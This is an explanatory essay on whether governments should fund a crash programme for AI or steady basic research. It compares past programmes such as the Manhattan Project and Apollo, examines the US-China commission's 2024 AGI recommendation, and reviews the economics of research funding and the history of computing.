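# Government research priorities for AI and the costs of crash programmes in technology races

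## What a crash programme is, and which races are compared

Governments have long funded scientific research, and they have occasionally tried to speed it up. During the Second World War the United States built an atomic bomb in about three years. In the 1960s it landed people on the Moon by a deadline that a president had announced. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in both efforts. Some government advisers want a similar programme for AI, some prefer steady research funding with no deadline, and some think states should agree not to race at all. All of them argue partly from history, so it helps to define the terms and describe that history.

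### Five terms

National statisticians count research by the rules in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. The manual defines basic research as work done mainly to understand the foundations of something, "without any particular application or use in view". One example is research on the general properties of algorithms that handle large amounts of data in real time. The manual calls basic research "oriented" when a funder expects the results to help with some broad problem, such as saving energy, but nobody can yet name the product.

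Applied research and development turns existing knowledge into a specified product or system. The OECD divides it into applied research, which looks for new knowledge with a practical aim, and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product. For example, studying how spammers make money in order to reduce spam is applied research, while writing a better filter is development. The OECD's manual warns against treating basic research, applied research and development as a fixed sequence, because development can also lead to questions for basic science.

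A crash programme is a state effort that concentrates money, people and authority on one goal and accepts waste and risk in order to reach it sooner. The name goes back to American military purchasing around 1940, when an Army laboratory bypassed the normal channels to build eighteen radar sets on a "crash" basis. *Assessment of Accelerated Acquisition of Defense Programs* (Van Atta, Kneece and Lippitz, 2016) uses the term more narrowly, for programmes that answer an urgent need with technology that is not yet ready, and in which cost does not drive the decisions. Its modern example is the F-117A stealth aircraft, which the Pentagon developed and fielded in four years. It classes the mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq as "rapid acquisition" because the makers used proven parts. Developing new technology quickly is much harder than buying proven technology quickly, and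 people who call for crash programmes do not always say which they mean.

A technology race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival may develop the technology first. For example, Soviet advances in nuclear weapons led the United States to speed up its work on long-range missiles and missile-carrying submarines, and American progress then gave the Soviet Union reason to speed up too.

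Sustained funding is support that stays roughly predictable for a decade or more and does not depend on a single deadline. The US Defense Department funded the ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet, this way from the late 1960s until 1990. Some long programmes lack sustained funding. The Congressional Research Service (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, follows American energy research through 35 budget years after the oil embargo of 1973. Funding rose sharply in the late 1970s and then fell through most of the 1980s, so a laboratory could not have relied on funding staying at its 1980 level.

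### The cases

Five episodes bear most directly on the choice over AI. The last two were themselves attempts to hurry AI.

| Case | Dates | Sponsor | Goal | Supposed rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | US government (Army) | An atomic bomb | Germany | Bombs dropped on Japan, August 1945 |
| Nuclear arms race | 1949–1991 | US and Soviet governments | An arsenal the other side could not overcome | Each other | Tens of thousands of warheads, later limited by treaty |
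| Apollo | 1960–1973 | US government (NASA) | People on the Moon and safely back | Soviet Union | Six landings, 1969–1972 |
| Fifth Generation project | 1982–1992 | Japan's trade and industry ministry | Computers that reason | American computer makers | Working prototypes, few buyers |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–1993 | US Defense Department | Machine intelligence for military use | Japan, Soviet Union | Useful components, main goal missed |

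The arms race differs from the other entries in the table because it was a contest involving many programmes on both sides, rather than a single programme, and had no defined end point. It is included because it is the longest record of what two states do when each fears falling behind.

The Manhattan Project was in large part a construction job, run by the Army with scientists in a supporting role. In September 1942 the Army gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, and a small committee with members from the Army, the Navy and the government's civilian science office set policy above him. According to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, nobody could tell which method would produce enough material for a bomb, so the scientists in charge had recommended pursuing four at once, three for separating the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs and one for making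 plutonium in a reactor. Funding several rival solutions because nobody knows which will work is called parallel paths. In November the committee dropped the centrifuge, a uranium method whose parts kept failing, and sent the other three methods straight to full-size plants, skipping the small trial plants that manufacturers normally build first. Private firms built and ran the plants. DuPont took on plutonium, and Groves also approached Union Carbide, Chrysler, General Electric and dozens of others, according to the Nuclear Museum. A laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), puts the peak workforce, in June 1944, at nearly one American in a thousand, or about 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making.

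NASA, the US space agency, had inherited a habit of doing its own research, but Apollo was too large and its deadline too near, so NASA's engineers mostly planned, wrote guidelines and checked what contractors built. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, the web edition of a NASA history, describes how the agency recruited an Air Force general, Samuel Phillips, from the Minuteman missile programme. His office directed more than 500 contractors, with authority over areas including design, purchasing, testing, spare parts and training. Phillips's managers treated cost, schedule and reliability as linked. President Kennedy had fixed the schedule and, by asking for a safe landing, the reliability, so only cost could vary. Scientists disliked trimming their experiments to fit the rocket and the calendar, and engineers disliked late changes to the experiments. At one point Wernher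 von Braun's rocket team was taking apart every second stage that a contractor delivered, which threatened the deadline. When NASA's head told them to trust American industry, one of the engineers showed him a rag like those they had been finding inside. The two sides agreed that a tenth of NASA's funding would go to keeping enough expertise in-house to check the contractors. At its peak, NASA's workforce included 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 in its own centres and 10,000 in universities, according to Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*.

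Both programmes had a central office that could settle disputes and a goal that anyone could check. The Congressional Research Service adds that the government was the only customer. Energy research had none of these advantages. Its goals (diverse supplies, commercial viability, a cleaner environment) conflicted, and private buyers had to want the result. The two programmes dealt with technical doubt differently. Groves funded rival methods side by side. The historian Thomas Haigh (2019) points out in *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?* that NASA, given two workable methods, took the better-proven and more expensive one. A crash programme can therefore spend money to save time in more than one way, and a government that wanted one for AI would have to choose between them.

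### How the names became slogans

Few people who call for "a Manhattan Project for" something have the original organisation in mind. Wellerstein counted that phrase and "a new Manhattan Project" in the American English part of Google's scanned books. Both were rare during the Cold War and began to rise only after the fall of the Soviet Union. The timing suggests that the phrase spread as the war itself receded from memory, though the count doesn't show why. Through an automatic news alert, he found the phrase applied to cancer, AIDS, solar power, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements, and the defence of the island of Manhattan against rising seas.

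Wellerstein's earlier essay *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (2012) describes what people who call for one seem to want. They would gather all the experts, give them nearly unlimited resources to pursue every lead, and expect results in three to five years. As a historian of the original project, Wellerstein sees an enormous gamble by a government that drew resources away from other necessary work, allowed almost no outside scrutiny, and invested so much that stopping became close to unthinkable. Even calling it a scientific effort is misleading, because Los Alamos accounted for about 4 percent of the spending and the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford for around 80 percent. He also notes that a public call for a new Manhattan Project is close to a contradiction, since Groves would have tried to censor any public call for the first one.

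The meaning of "moonshot" has drifted further. Haigh wrote his essay after hearing a radio talk by Astro Teller, "Captain of Moonshots" at X, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. Teller advised teams to begin a project by trying to prove that it could not work, and to drop it early and cheaply if they succeeded. X had abandoned a cargo airship, for example, because the first one would have cost too much to build. Haigh objects that NASA did the opposite. In 1961 it accepted a fixed goal and a fixed date, when it had achieved fifteen minutes of human spaceflight and had not decided whether to launch one spacecraft or assemble it in orbit from parts. NASA could not give up or make money from the project, and Haigh writes that "nothing economically viable or practical deserves to be called a moonshot".

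That last line is a polemical definition, and many people reasonably use the word more loosely. But Haigh is right that the two methods suit different problems. A firm that tests many cheap ideas and drops most of them is looking for something worth doing, whereas NASA already knew what it had to do and spent money to reduce the risk of failure. Haigh adds that nobody can schedule a project that depends on a fundamental scientific breakthrough. An AI "moonshot" could mean either method, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the other.

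### What a handful of cases can show

Five cases is a very small sample, and the cases are not independent. The arms race grew out of the Manhattan Project. Apollo took Phillips and its management methods from the missile programmes of the arms race. American officials launched the Strategic Computing Initiative partly because Japan had launched the Fifth Generation project.

People also remember successes more than failures. If governments had started twenty crash programmes and four had worked, someone who had heard of those four and one failure would put the success rate at 80 percent, when it was actually 20 percent. Wellerstein argues that the Manhattan Project faced long odds in 1942 and 1943, and that it looks like a sound bet now only because it worked. Hardly anyone asks for a new War on Cancer, the American research campaign of the 1970s, because cancer still kills so many people.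 Yet the campaign taught researchers a great deal, and doctors can now treat many cancers. Politicians also do not ask for another Future Combat System, a US Army programme to build a network of new ground vehicles. The Army set a schedule that the programme could not meet, and the Secretary of Defense eventually cancelled it.

A fairer sample would start from everything that governments tried. Van Atta and colleagues came close to this for American weapons. They reviewed about 330 major purchases since 1975 and found 18 that someone had tried to accelerate. They studied 11 of these closely, and only the F-117A counted as a crash programme. This sample is still biased, because they chose the 11 partly for how much information was available, and they accept that others might have listed a different 18. But the study does show that crash programmes are rare, which leaves too few to calculate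 a dependable success rate.

Nobody can say with confidence how the Manhattan Project or Apollo would have turned out if any one of its advantages had been missing. The United States had Groves in charge when it built the first bomb, but Gosling lists many other advantages: two oceans between its factories and the enemy, refugee physicists from Europe, and British theoretical work that Britain, fighting for survival, lacked the resources to follow up. Apollo had a clear goal and a strong central office, but it also had a budget protected by Kennedy's memory after his assassination, and Johnson had huge majorities in Congress.

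One well-documented failure can still refute the claim that money and determination are always enough, which is a reason to study the computing programmes alongside the famous successes. A detailed record can also connect a decision to its consequence within one case. Gosling can show, for example, that skipping the trial plants led to repeated shutdowns when the full-size plants started up, regardless of how many other programmes there were.

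### Three views of what to do about AI

People read this record in three main ways. Supporters of a national crash programme believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental tasks, will gain a lasting advantage, so a state should concentrate its effort on getting there first. Supporters of steady funding think governments do most good by paying for basic research over decades, particularly where companies have no reason to pay for it. Opponents of racing worry chiefly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. They believe hurrying towards it is the main danger, and they want agreements that remove the need to hurry.

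Supporters and critics of crash programmes disagree partly about values, but much of their disagreement is about facts. One question is whether the rival is really racing, since a crash programme against an opponent who has barely started achieves little and may provoke the race it was meant to win. Another is whether AI has a runway, meaning that the remaining steps are known and more money would speed up progress. If it does, there is much more reason both to concentrate effort and to worry about where that effort leads. The two sides differ over the drawbacks of haste, which include accidents, secrecy and expense, as well as the loss of staff and equipment from other research to the priority programme. They also disagree about whether the race would leave a country with a lasting base of knowledge and skilled people or an expensive machine with a single use.

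## The case for a national crash programme in AI

The best-known call for an American crash programme in AI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on China. Congress created the commission in 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that a Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing, and that the commission publishes an annual report with recommendations, which Congress is free to ignore.

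The commission's November 2024 report made 32 recommendations, with AGI at the top of the list, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that was superb at mathematics but poor at negotiating would not meet this standard.

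### What the commission asked for

The recommendation named two measures. The first would give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign broad multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The second would give a "DX rating" to goods and services that AI developers need, which would put the government's orders ahead of everyone else's. According to Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay from the same week, this priority would cover every AI chip that Nvidia sells, the chips already running in American data centres, the models of any company doing AGI research, and equipment such as electrical transformers. The government could not seize private property, but it would come close to commanding any resource the programme needed. The essay puts the possible cost at hundreds of billions of dollars over a few years.

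Its author also complained that the commission never argued for any of this. One chapter of the nearly 800-page report compares American and Chinese AI in reasonable detail, but the author could find the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" only in the recommendation, and guessed that someone had added the recommendation to test public reaction. The commission did not say who would lead the programme, whether the companies would have to merge, who would choose between their technical approaches, whether their many foreign employees could take part, or whether the public could use the result. These are large gaps, because the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a central office to settle such disputes.

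The commission did not publicly repeat the request a year later. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) contains no AGI programme, although one item, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified. The closest public equivalent is "Quantum First", a national goal of getting quantum computers to outperform ordinary ones in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science by 2030, whereas the AGI recommendation had no deadline. On AI, the commission concentrated on chips. It wanted American firms to rent out access to many of their advanced chips through the cloud instead of selling them to China, and to report customers they suspected of military use or spying.

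In 2026 it seems to have gone further in that direction. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on a different concern, that China is spreading freely available AI models through its factories and gathering industrial data that could give it an advantage even without the best chips. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, reports 30 recommendations. Those on AI would require independent security reviews of Chinese models in sensitive uses, and would require companies that export advanced AI chips to China to show that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI programme.

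The commission's public advice on lengthening the US lead has moved from speeding up US work towards slowing China down, which needs no large new budget. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commission believes export controls are keeping China's military behind. Its members mostly call for tighter controls in the interviews and broadcasts that the USCC lists for November and early December 2026.

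### The argument in four premises

The commission never published a full argument for its 2024 recommendation, but its members gave most of one in interviews, and other supporters have filled in the rest. It has four premises:

1. The first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage.
2. China will not stop, whatever the United States does.
3. Companies alone will not supply enough security, electrical power and coordination.
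4. A state can buy speed, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo showed.

Jacob Helberg, then a commissioner, gave Reuters the historical version of the first premise, that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). This is plausible but imprecise. Being first to exploit a technology is different from being first to invent it, and a claim about what often happens is a weak basis for spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

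A stronger version relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note from Rhodium Group, describes this idea as central to the American debate over technology controls. Suppose two countries are six months apart, and AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level. In the six months before the second country reaches that level, the first does what used to be a year's work, which doubles its lead measured in work done. If the next generation of AI speeds up research again, the lead keeps growing. In most technologies the follower catches up because copying is easier than inventing, but here the leader might pull away faster than the follower could copy.

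The advantage lasts only if the speed-up continues and the follower cannot steal or reproduce the leader's work. The leader also has to turn better AI into military or economic strength before the gap closes. The commission was more specific about quantum computers, where the mechanism is fairly clear. Much of the world's encryption rests on problems that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve, so the first state to own one could read other states' secrets until they changed their codes. The commission named no comparable mechanism in its AGI recommendation. Hyperdimensional's essay asks whether AGI will be more like electricity, which every modern army needs but nobody regards as a weapon in itself. A "Manhattan Project for electricity" would have made little sense, because the gains came from using electricity in thousands of different ways. The original Manhattan Project also fits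 the case for a lasting advantage poorly, because the United States built the bomb first but kept its monopoly for only four years.

On the second premise, Helberg said that China was "racing towards AGI". Kuiken was more careful. In an interview with Axios in early 2025, he said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. On this view, a crash programme is a form of insurance. Power stations and data centres take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of a rival's programme will start late, and supporters think that losing would be far worse than running an unnecessary programme. The commission reasoned the same way about quantum computing in 2025, when it presumed that China was racing and was probably hiding its most advanced work.

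A crash programme is reasonable insurance against a rival that keeps secrets, but if a lack of evidence counts as a sign of concealment, nothing could show that the rival is not racing. Some outside evidence points away from such a race, including Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, which describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways. The insurance argument also assumes that the programme would not itself increase the danger, but opponents of racing say it would.

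The comparisons to the Manhattan and Apollo programmes are meant to support the fourth premise. Both programmes reached a hard goal quickly. Whether an AI programme could do the same depends on whether AI has a runway, which the commission did not discuss.

The argument depends most on its first premise. If the second country to build AGI would soon have much the same power as the first, neither China's determination nor a state's ability to speed up development by spending more would be a reason to hurry. A weaker premise, that it would be dangerous to fall far behind, is easier to defend but only supports keeping up. The third premise is needed because someone could accept that being first matters enormously and still conclude that American companies will build AGI first without a government programme.

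### The companies that are already racing

The most obvious objection to a crash programme is that it is unclear what the government would add. Hyperdimensional's essay raised this objection, and it has grown stronger since 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a surge of AI spending that some observers regard as the largest any technology has driven.

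Kuiken told Axios that the programme would work through AI companies. He argued that everyone was heading towards AGI anyway, that the government would use contracts to make sure the United States got there first, and that the Manhattan Project and Apollo "were all contracts with industry". Private firms did do most of the building in both cases. But DuPont had no commercial customers for plutonium when the Army approached it, and there was no commercial market for trips to the Moon, so the work would not have happened without government contracts. AI companies already have customers and investors, and a federal contract might pay them for work they would have done anyway.

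A better argument for a national programme is that companies have too little reason to provide some of what the country needs, and security is the clearest example. If foreign spies steal a model, the company loses some of its profits but the country could lose its lead, so the company will probably spend less on protection than the country would want. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat now at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, expect the most expensive models to cost as much as $100 billion to train by 2027, which would make them national assets that need protection from theft and manipulation. They add that private money is heavily biased towards generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. If another approach turned out to work better, China might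 find it first.

Helberg also called energy infrastructure a significant bottleneck in training large models, and suggested faster permits for data centres as one way for government and industry to work together. The general idea of such cooperation had wide support by mid-2026, when a commission set up by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called for a new model of public-private partnership in its final report, *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026).

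These are good reasons for the government to set security standards, speed up permits and fund neglected research, but it could do so without a single national programme, and most of this would cost much less than hundreds of billions of dollars. It would need a programme only to pool chips, using a DX rating to gather those that competing companies now hold and put them behind one effort. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst quoted in Hyperdimensional's essay, thought China could do the same and could build a huge data centre in about six months, because it has the power supply and construction capacity. If he is right, a contest between two state programmes might suit China better than the present contest between companies. The essay also doubts that the Defense Department would make good technical choices, such as how to divide computing between training new models and running existing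 ones.

### Apollo instead of Manhattan

Chessen and Martell want a national programme but think the commission was wrong to choose the Manhattan Project as its model, because that project was secret, run by the military, and aimed at one weapon. Apollo was public and civilian, and by their account it involved the whole of society.

Openness matters to them mainly because of trust. They argue that Americans will not adopt AI they distrust, and that a secret military programme would feed suspicion and concentrate power in a few hands. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but people still associate it with the bomb. They also doubt that secrecy would work, because the knowledge behind modern AI has spread around the world since 2017.

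They reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that would settle the contest just by existing. They expect the advantage to go to the country that uses AI most widely, so their programme would spread AI through the economy as well as build it. It would teach people to use AI and set up offices to bring new methods to small businesses, much as agricultural extension offices do for farmers. It would also pay for alternative technical approaches, safety research, national data collections and new power plants, especially nuclear ones.

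The programme's public purpose would be civilian. Chessen and Martell name personalised education, health care and better-run government as goals alongside cyber defence. They also propose diplomacy with China and presenting the work as peaceful science, in the hope of avoiding a militarised race.

This version deals with several of the weaknesses in the commission's proposal, but it gives up much of what made Apollo fast. Chessen and Martell replace Apollo's single goal and fixed date with a long list of goals, some of which could conflict, as the goals of American energy research did. Their proposal is closer to a broad programme of public investment than to a crash programme as defined here. It also weakens the first premise, because reaching AGI a few months early matters less if the winner is the country that uses AI best. Apollo was a race against the Soviet Union, so the name alone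 is unlikely to reassure China.

Kuiken cited both programmes as examples of the same thing. When Axios asked him about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks the country would have to confront, and said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. That is a serious reason to care who wins, but it assumes the winner can control what it has built.

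### How far the government has gone

By late 2026 the US government had adopted the aim of leading in AI more clearly than the commission's proposals for achieving it. In March 2025 President Donald Trump wrote to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking how the United States could secure its position as the unrivalled leader in technologies such as AI, quantum information science and nuclear technology. He modelled the letter on President Roosevelt's 1944 letter to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. Trump's letter did not create a programme. The Genesis Mission, which followed that November, is a federal effort to use AI in scientific research.

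The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (August 2026) treats AI as one priority among several. It takes three areas of military dominance from the president's security strategy: undersea warfare, space, and AI with autonomy. The goal is "clear technological superiority" in the first two and the milder "competitive advantage" in AI. The strategy also tells agencies to work with private companies because the companies have critical capabilities the government lacks.

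On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026), the task force will coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States in the lead, and consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. Jay Clayton leads it, although *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as a joint head. Other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

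The Associated Press reported no budget, deadline or contracts for it. A week earlier, Trump had hosted the heads of the AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to, in effect, police themselves.

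## The case for steady funding of basic research

In 1944 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, in a letter that Trump imitated in 2025, how the country could use in peacetime what it had learned from organising science for war. Bush's wartime office had overseen the early work on the atomic bomb, but for peacetime he recommended that the government pay universities to do basic research, for years at a time and with few conditions. His reply is still the best-known case for sustained funding, although economists later gave a better reason for it than he did.

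### Bush's report

Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, called basic research "scientific capital". Applied researchers use it to make new products, so a country that stops adding to it will eventually run short. He thought the United States had stopped adding to it. For more than five years its scientists had worked on narrow military projects, and the war had kept about 150,000 students from taking degrees in science and technology. Americans had also relied on discoveries made in Europe, which Bush thought could no longer supply them.

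He didn't expect industry to fill the gap. Between 1930 and 1940, industry and government more than doubled their research spending, from $140 million to $309 million, but almost all of it went on applied work. Research spending at universities, where most basic research took place, rose from $20 million to $31 million.

Bush wanted Congress to create a single civilian agency that could commit money for five years or longer. The agency would have no other duties, because he believed that research always loses when it competes with day-to-day operations. Universities would choose their own staff and methods. The sums were modest even for the time. Medical research would get at most $5 million in the first year, rising to perhaps $20 million a year, and scholarships and fellowships would get about $30 million a year. Congress created the agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), in 1950,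 and its first grant was for $10,300.

Bush saw value in some concentrated efforts, and credited government coordination with getting penicillin from the laboratory to the troops in a fraction of the usual time. But someone had already discovered penicillin, and Bush thought coordination worked best in the development phase that follows a discovery. His view suggests that crash programmes depend on earlier discoveries, and that a country gets those discoveries through basic research.

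The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, points out that Bush had a stake in the matter, since he feared that peace would break up the corps of government-funded scientists he had recruited. That is a reason to check his argument, which is incomplete. Bush said that commercial pressure keeps companies away from basic research, but he did not explain why. If basic research is so valuable, companies should be able to profit from it.

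### Why companies pay for too little of it

Two economists who worked with the RAND Corporation, Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, explained why they often can't. Nelson's paper appeared in 1959 and Arrow's in 1962.

Nelson began by separating what research is worth to society from what it is worth to whoever pays for it. Suppose a study costs $10 million and would eventually bring $30 million in benefits, of which the company funding it could collect $6 million. Society should want the study, but the company would lose $4 million and will sensibly refuse to fund it. The other $24 million is a spillover, a benefit to people who did not pay. Many kinds of business activity have spillovers, but Nelson and Arrow argued that those from basic research are unusually large, for reasons that build on each other.

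The results of basic research are uncertain. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera while studying the disease. They fell ill and recovered. Not wanting to waste them, he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, but they stayed healthy. Pasteur changed direction to find out why, and the work led to new vaccines that no one could have planned for. A company that pays for basic research may get a discovery that is useful only to some other industry, so Nelson expected most of the companies that support it to have many different products.

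Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why insurance, which people normally use to deal with uncertainty, fails for research. Success depends partly on luck and partly on effort, and an outsider cannot easily tell which was missing. An insurer that paid out whenever a project failed would remove much of the incentive to make it succeed. A large company can run many small projects and let the successes cover the failures, but Arrow considered this only a partial solution.

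The results are also distant. A company that has to survive the next few years will give little weight to income twenty years away, even if it is confident that the income will come.

Knowledge is also hard to own. Arrow argued that it is hard to sell because buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Patents only partly solve this. If an inventor discovers that a certain metal resists heat, everyone who uses the metal for that purpose could in principle pay a fee. But the discovery may also prompt a second inventor to test similar metals, and that inventor's success will owe something to the first. A patent system that charged for every such contribution would be impossibly complicated. The problem is worst for basic research, because its main users are other researchers.

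Stronger ownership would limit the use of discoveries. Once knowledge exists, sharing it costs almost nothing, so any price needlessly excludes some people who could have put it to good use. A company can profit from a discovery only by restricting access to it, and the more effectively it does so, the less the rest of society benefits.

Arrow showed that even perfect ownership of an invention would leave the inventor's reward too small. His proof was general, but a made-up example illustrates it. Suppose buyers will take 100 units of a product, minus one for each dollar of its price, and an invention cuts the cost of making each unit from $60 to $50. In a competitive industry the old price is $60 and buyers take 40 units. The inventor can charge manufacturers a royalty of up to $10 a unit, which brings in at most $400. If the product sold at its new cost of $50 instead, buyers would gain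 $450: $10 on each of the original 40 units, and another $50 in total on the 10 extra units. An invention that cost $425 to develop would therefore be worth having, but its inventor would lose at least $25.

A monopolist has even less to gain in this example. With costs of $60 a unit, its best price is $80, at which it sells 20 units and makes $400. With costs of $50, it charges $75, sells 25 units and makes $625. The invention is worth only $225 to it because it was already making $400. Nelson was more hopeful about large and secure companies, since they can wait longer and use a wider range of unexpected results. Both points can be true, because a dominant company may be better able to pay for research but less eager to change its products in response to it.

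Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that does not need a profit, has to finance research if society is to get enough of it. He also argued that, because there is little evidence early on about which approach is best, it makes sense to start with a wide variety and drop the weaker ones as results come in. This resembles the parallel paths of the Manhattan Project, but Arrow's version requires every team to see every other team's results, which neither a secret programme nor a group of competing companies would allow.

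The argument shows that companies will spend too little, but not how much governments should spend. Arrow thought the best anyone could do was to estimate the returns on past research and adjust spending accordingly. Economists have since tried to measure those returns. Arrow also cited the view of Charles Hitch, a RAND colleague, that governments avoid risky inventions and centralise too much. Governments may do no better than the market, so the results of their past attempts matter.

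### What public money did for computing

The best evidence comes from computing, where the sponsors are unusually easy to trace. *Lessons from History* (1999) follows several technologies from their first grants to commercial use. It is a chapter of *Funding a Revolution*, a study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science.

One of these technologies is the relational database, which stores information in linked tables and is now used by much of the world's business software. Ted Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed the idea in 1970. IBM saw it as a threat to its existing database products, but Codd published his work anyway, and Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong at the University of California, Berkeley, decided to build a working system. The Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, both turned Stonebraker down because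 the Defense Department was already paying for other database work. The NSF, the Air Force's research office and another part of the Navy agreed to fund the project. The Berkeley team gave away the code for its system, Ingres, and Stonebraker started a company to sell a commercial version. Competition of this kind helped push IBM to continue with its own relational system. IBM's position was close to that of Arrow's monopolist, because it had the idea first and had good reason not to hurry with it.

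Time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, began with a small NSF grant for work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where a system connected 24 terminals across the campus by 1964. The system showed that the idea could work, but not whether it could serve many more users or keep them from damaging each other's files. DARPA funded research on those problems through Project MAC, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970 and produced a system that eventually supported 1,000 users. The minicomputers that dominated the market in the 1970s and early 1980s used the results.

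The internet took longer to develop. Paul Baran at RAND worked out in 1961 how a network could send messages in small packets, and Donald Davies did so independently in Britain in 1965. DARPA paid for the ARPANET to link the computers its contractors already had and make better use of them. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, did not take part. In 1975, seven years after the first contract, DARPA handed the running of the network to another defence agency. In the 1980s the NSF built networks for university researchers. One of these absorbed the ARPANET in 1989, nearly thirty years after Baran's work, and became the backbone of the internet. Hardly anyone involved had planned for email or the web.

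The National Research Council draws two main lessons from cases like these. The first is that public money did the most good where the payoff was too distant or too widely shared for companies to fund the work, and that it had to continue for a long time. In computing, the delay between research and products often ran to decades. The second is that it helped to have several agencies that chose projects differently, since a researcher like Stonebraker needed to persuade only one of them. DARPA made large awards to a few centres and let its managers choose the projects, while the NSF spread smaller grants widely on the advice of other scientists.

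That second lesson contradicts Bush, who wanted as few separate agencies as possible. But the Navy, the National Institutes of Health and the Atomic Energy Commission all expanded their own research during the five years Congress took to create the NSF, and American computing later benefited from this spread of research across agencies.

Public money also paid for training. From 1973 to the mid-1990s federal agencies funded about 70 percent of university research in computer science. American universities awarded 19 doctorates in the subject in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995. Many industrial research managers told the council that educated students were the most valuable product of university research.

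This is good evidence that public funding mattered, but it has the same weakness as the evidence from famous crash programmes, because people choose to trace the technologies that succeeded. The council calls its cases "select examples" and doesn't count the grants that led nowhere. It also can't show how long the same inventions would have taken without public money. It includes one large counterexample, the personal computer, which came mostly from companies such as Xerox and Apple, although public money had supported some of the earlier ideas, including the mouse.

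The cases are also better evidence for long-term funding than for basic research in the strict sense. The ARPANET and Project MAC were attempts to build working systems, and the Defense Department paid for them because it expected to use the results. Like Bush's proposal, both projects involved patience, openness and freedom for the researchers.

### Who paid for neural networks and reinforcement learning

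AI followed a similar path at first. IBM and AT&T began small AI programmes in the 1950s and scaled them back when it became clear that marketable results might be more than ten years away. DARPA then provided most of the money, with smaller amounts from the NSF, NASA and the Navy. Federal agencies also cut funding for machine translation and, for a while, speech recognition when early progress disappointed them.

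Britain made a sharper break. In 1972 its Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess AI from outside the field. His 1973 report divided the subject into automation for particular tasks, computer models of the brain, and general-purpose robots meant to connect the two. Lighthill thought the first two were worth pursuing but that the attempt to connect them had largely failed. He blamed much of this failure on what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches through possible moves may solve a toy problem, but in a realistic one the number of possibilities grows too quickly for any computer to search them all.

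The council reduced its support, and serious AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities, notably Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Edinburgh's work on Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy from a heap of parts, stopped. Ten years later the British government reversed course and launched the Alvey programme, a £350 million effort by government and industry in advanced computing, largely because Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project.

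Lighthill was mostly right about the methods of his day. The search techniques he criticised ran into the obstacle he described, and a funder who ignored him would have paid for much disappointing work. The mistake was to treat a fair judgement of current methods as a guide to the whole field's future. A government that cuts a field back for ten years also cannot rebuild it just by restoring the money, because the people who would have trained the next generation have moved away or changed subject.

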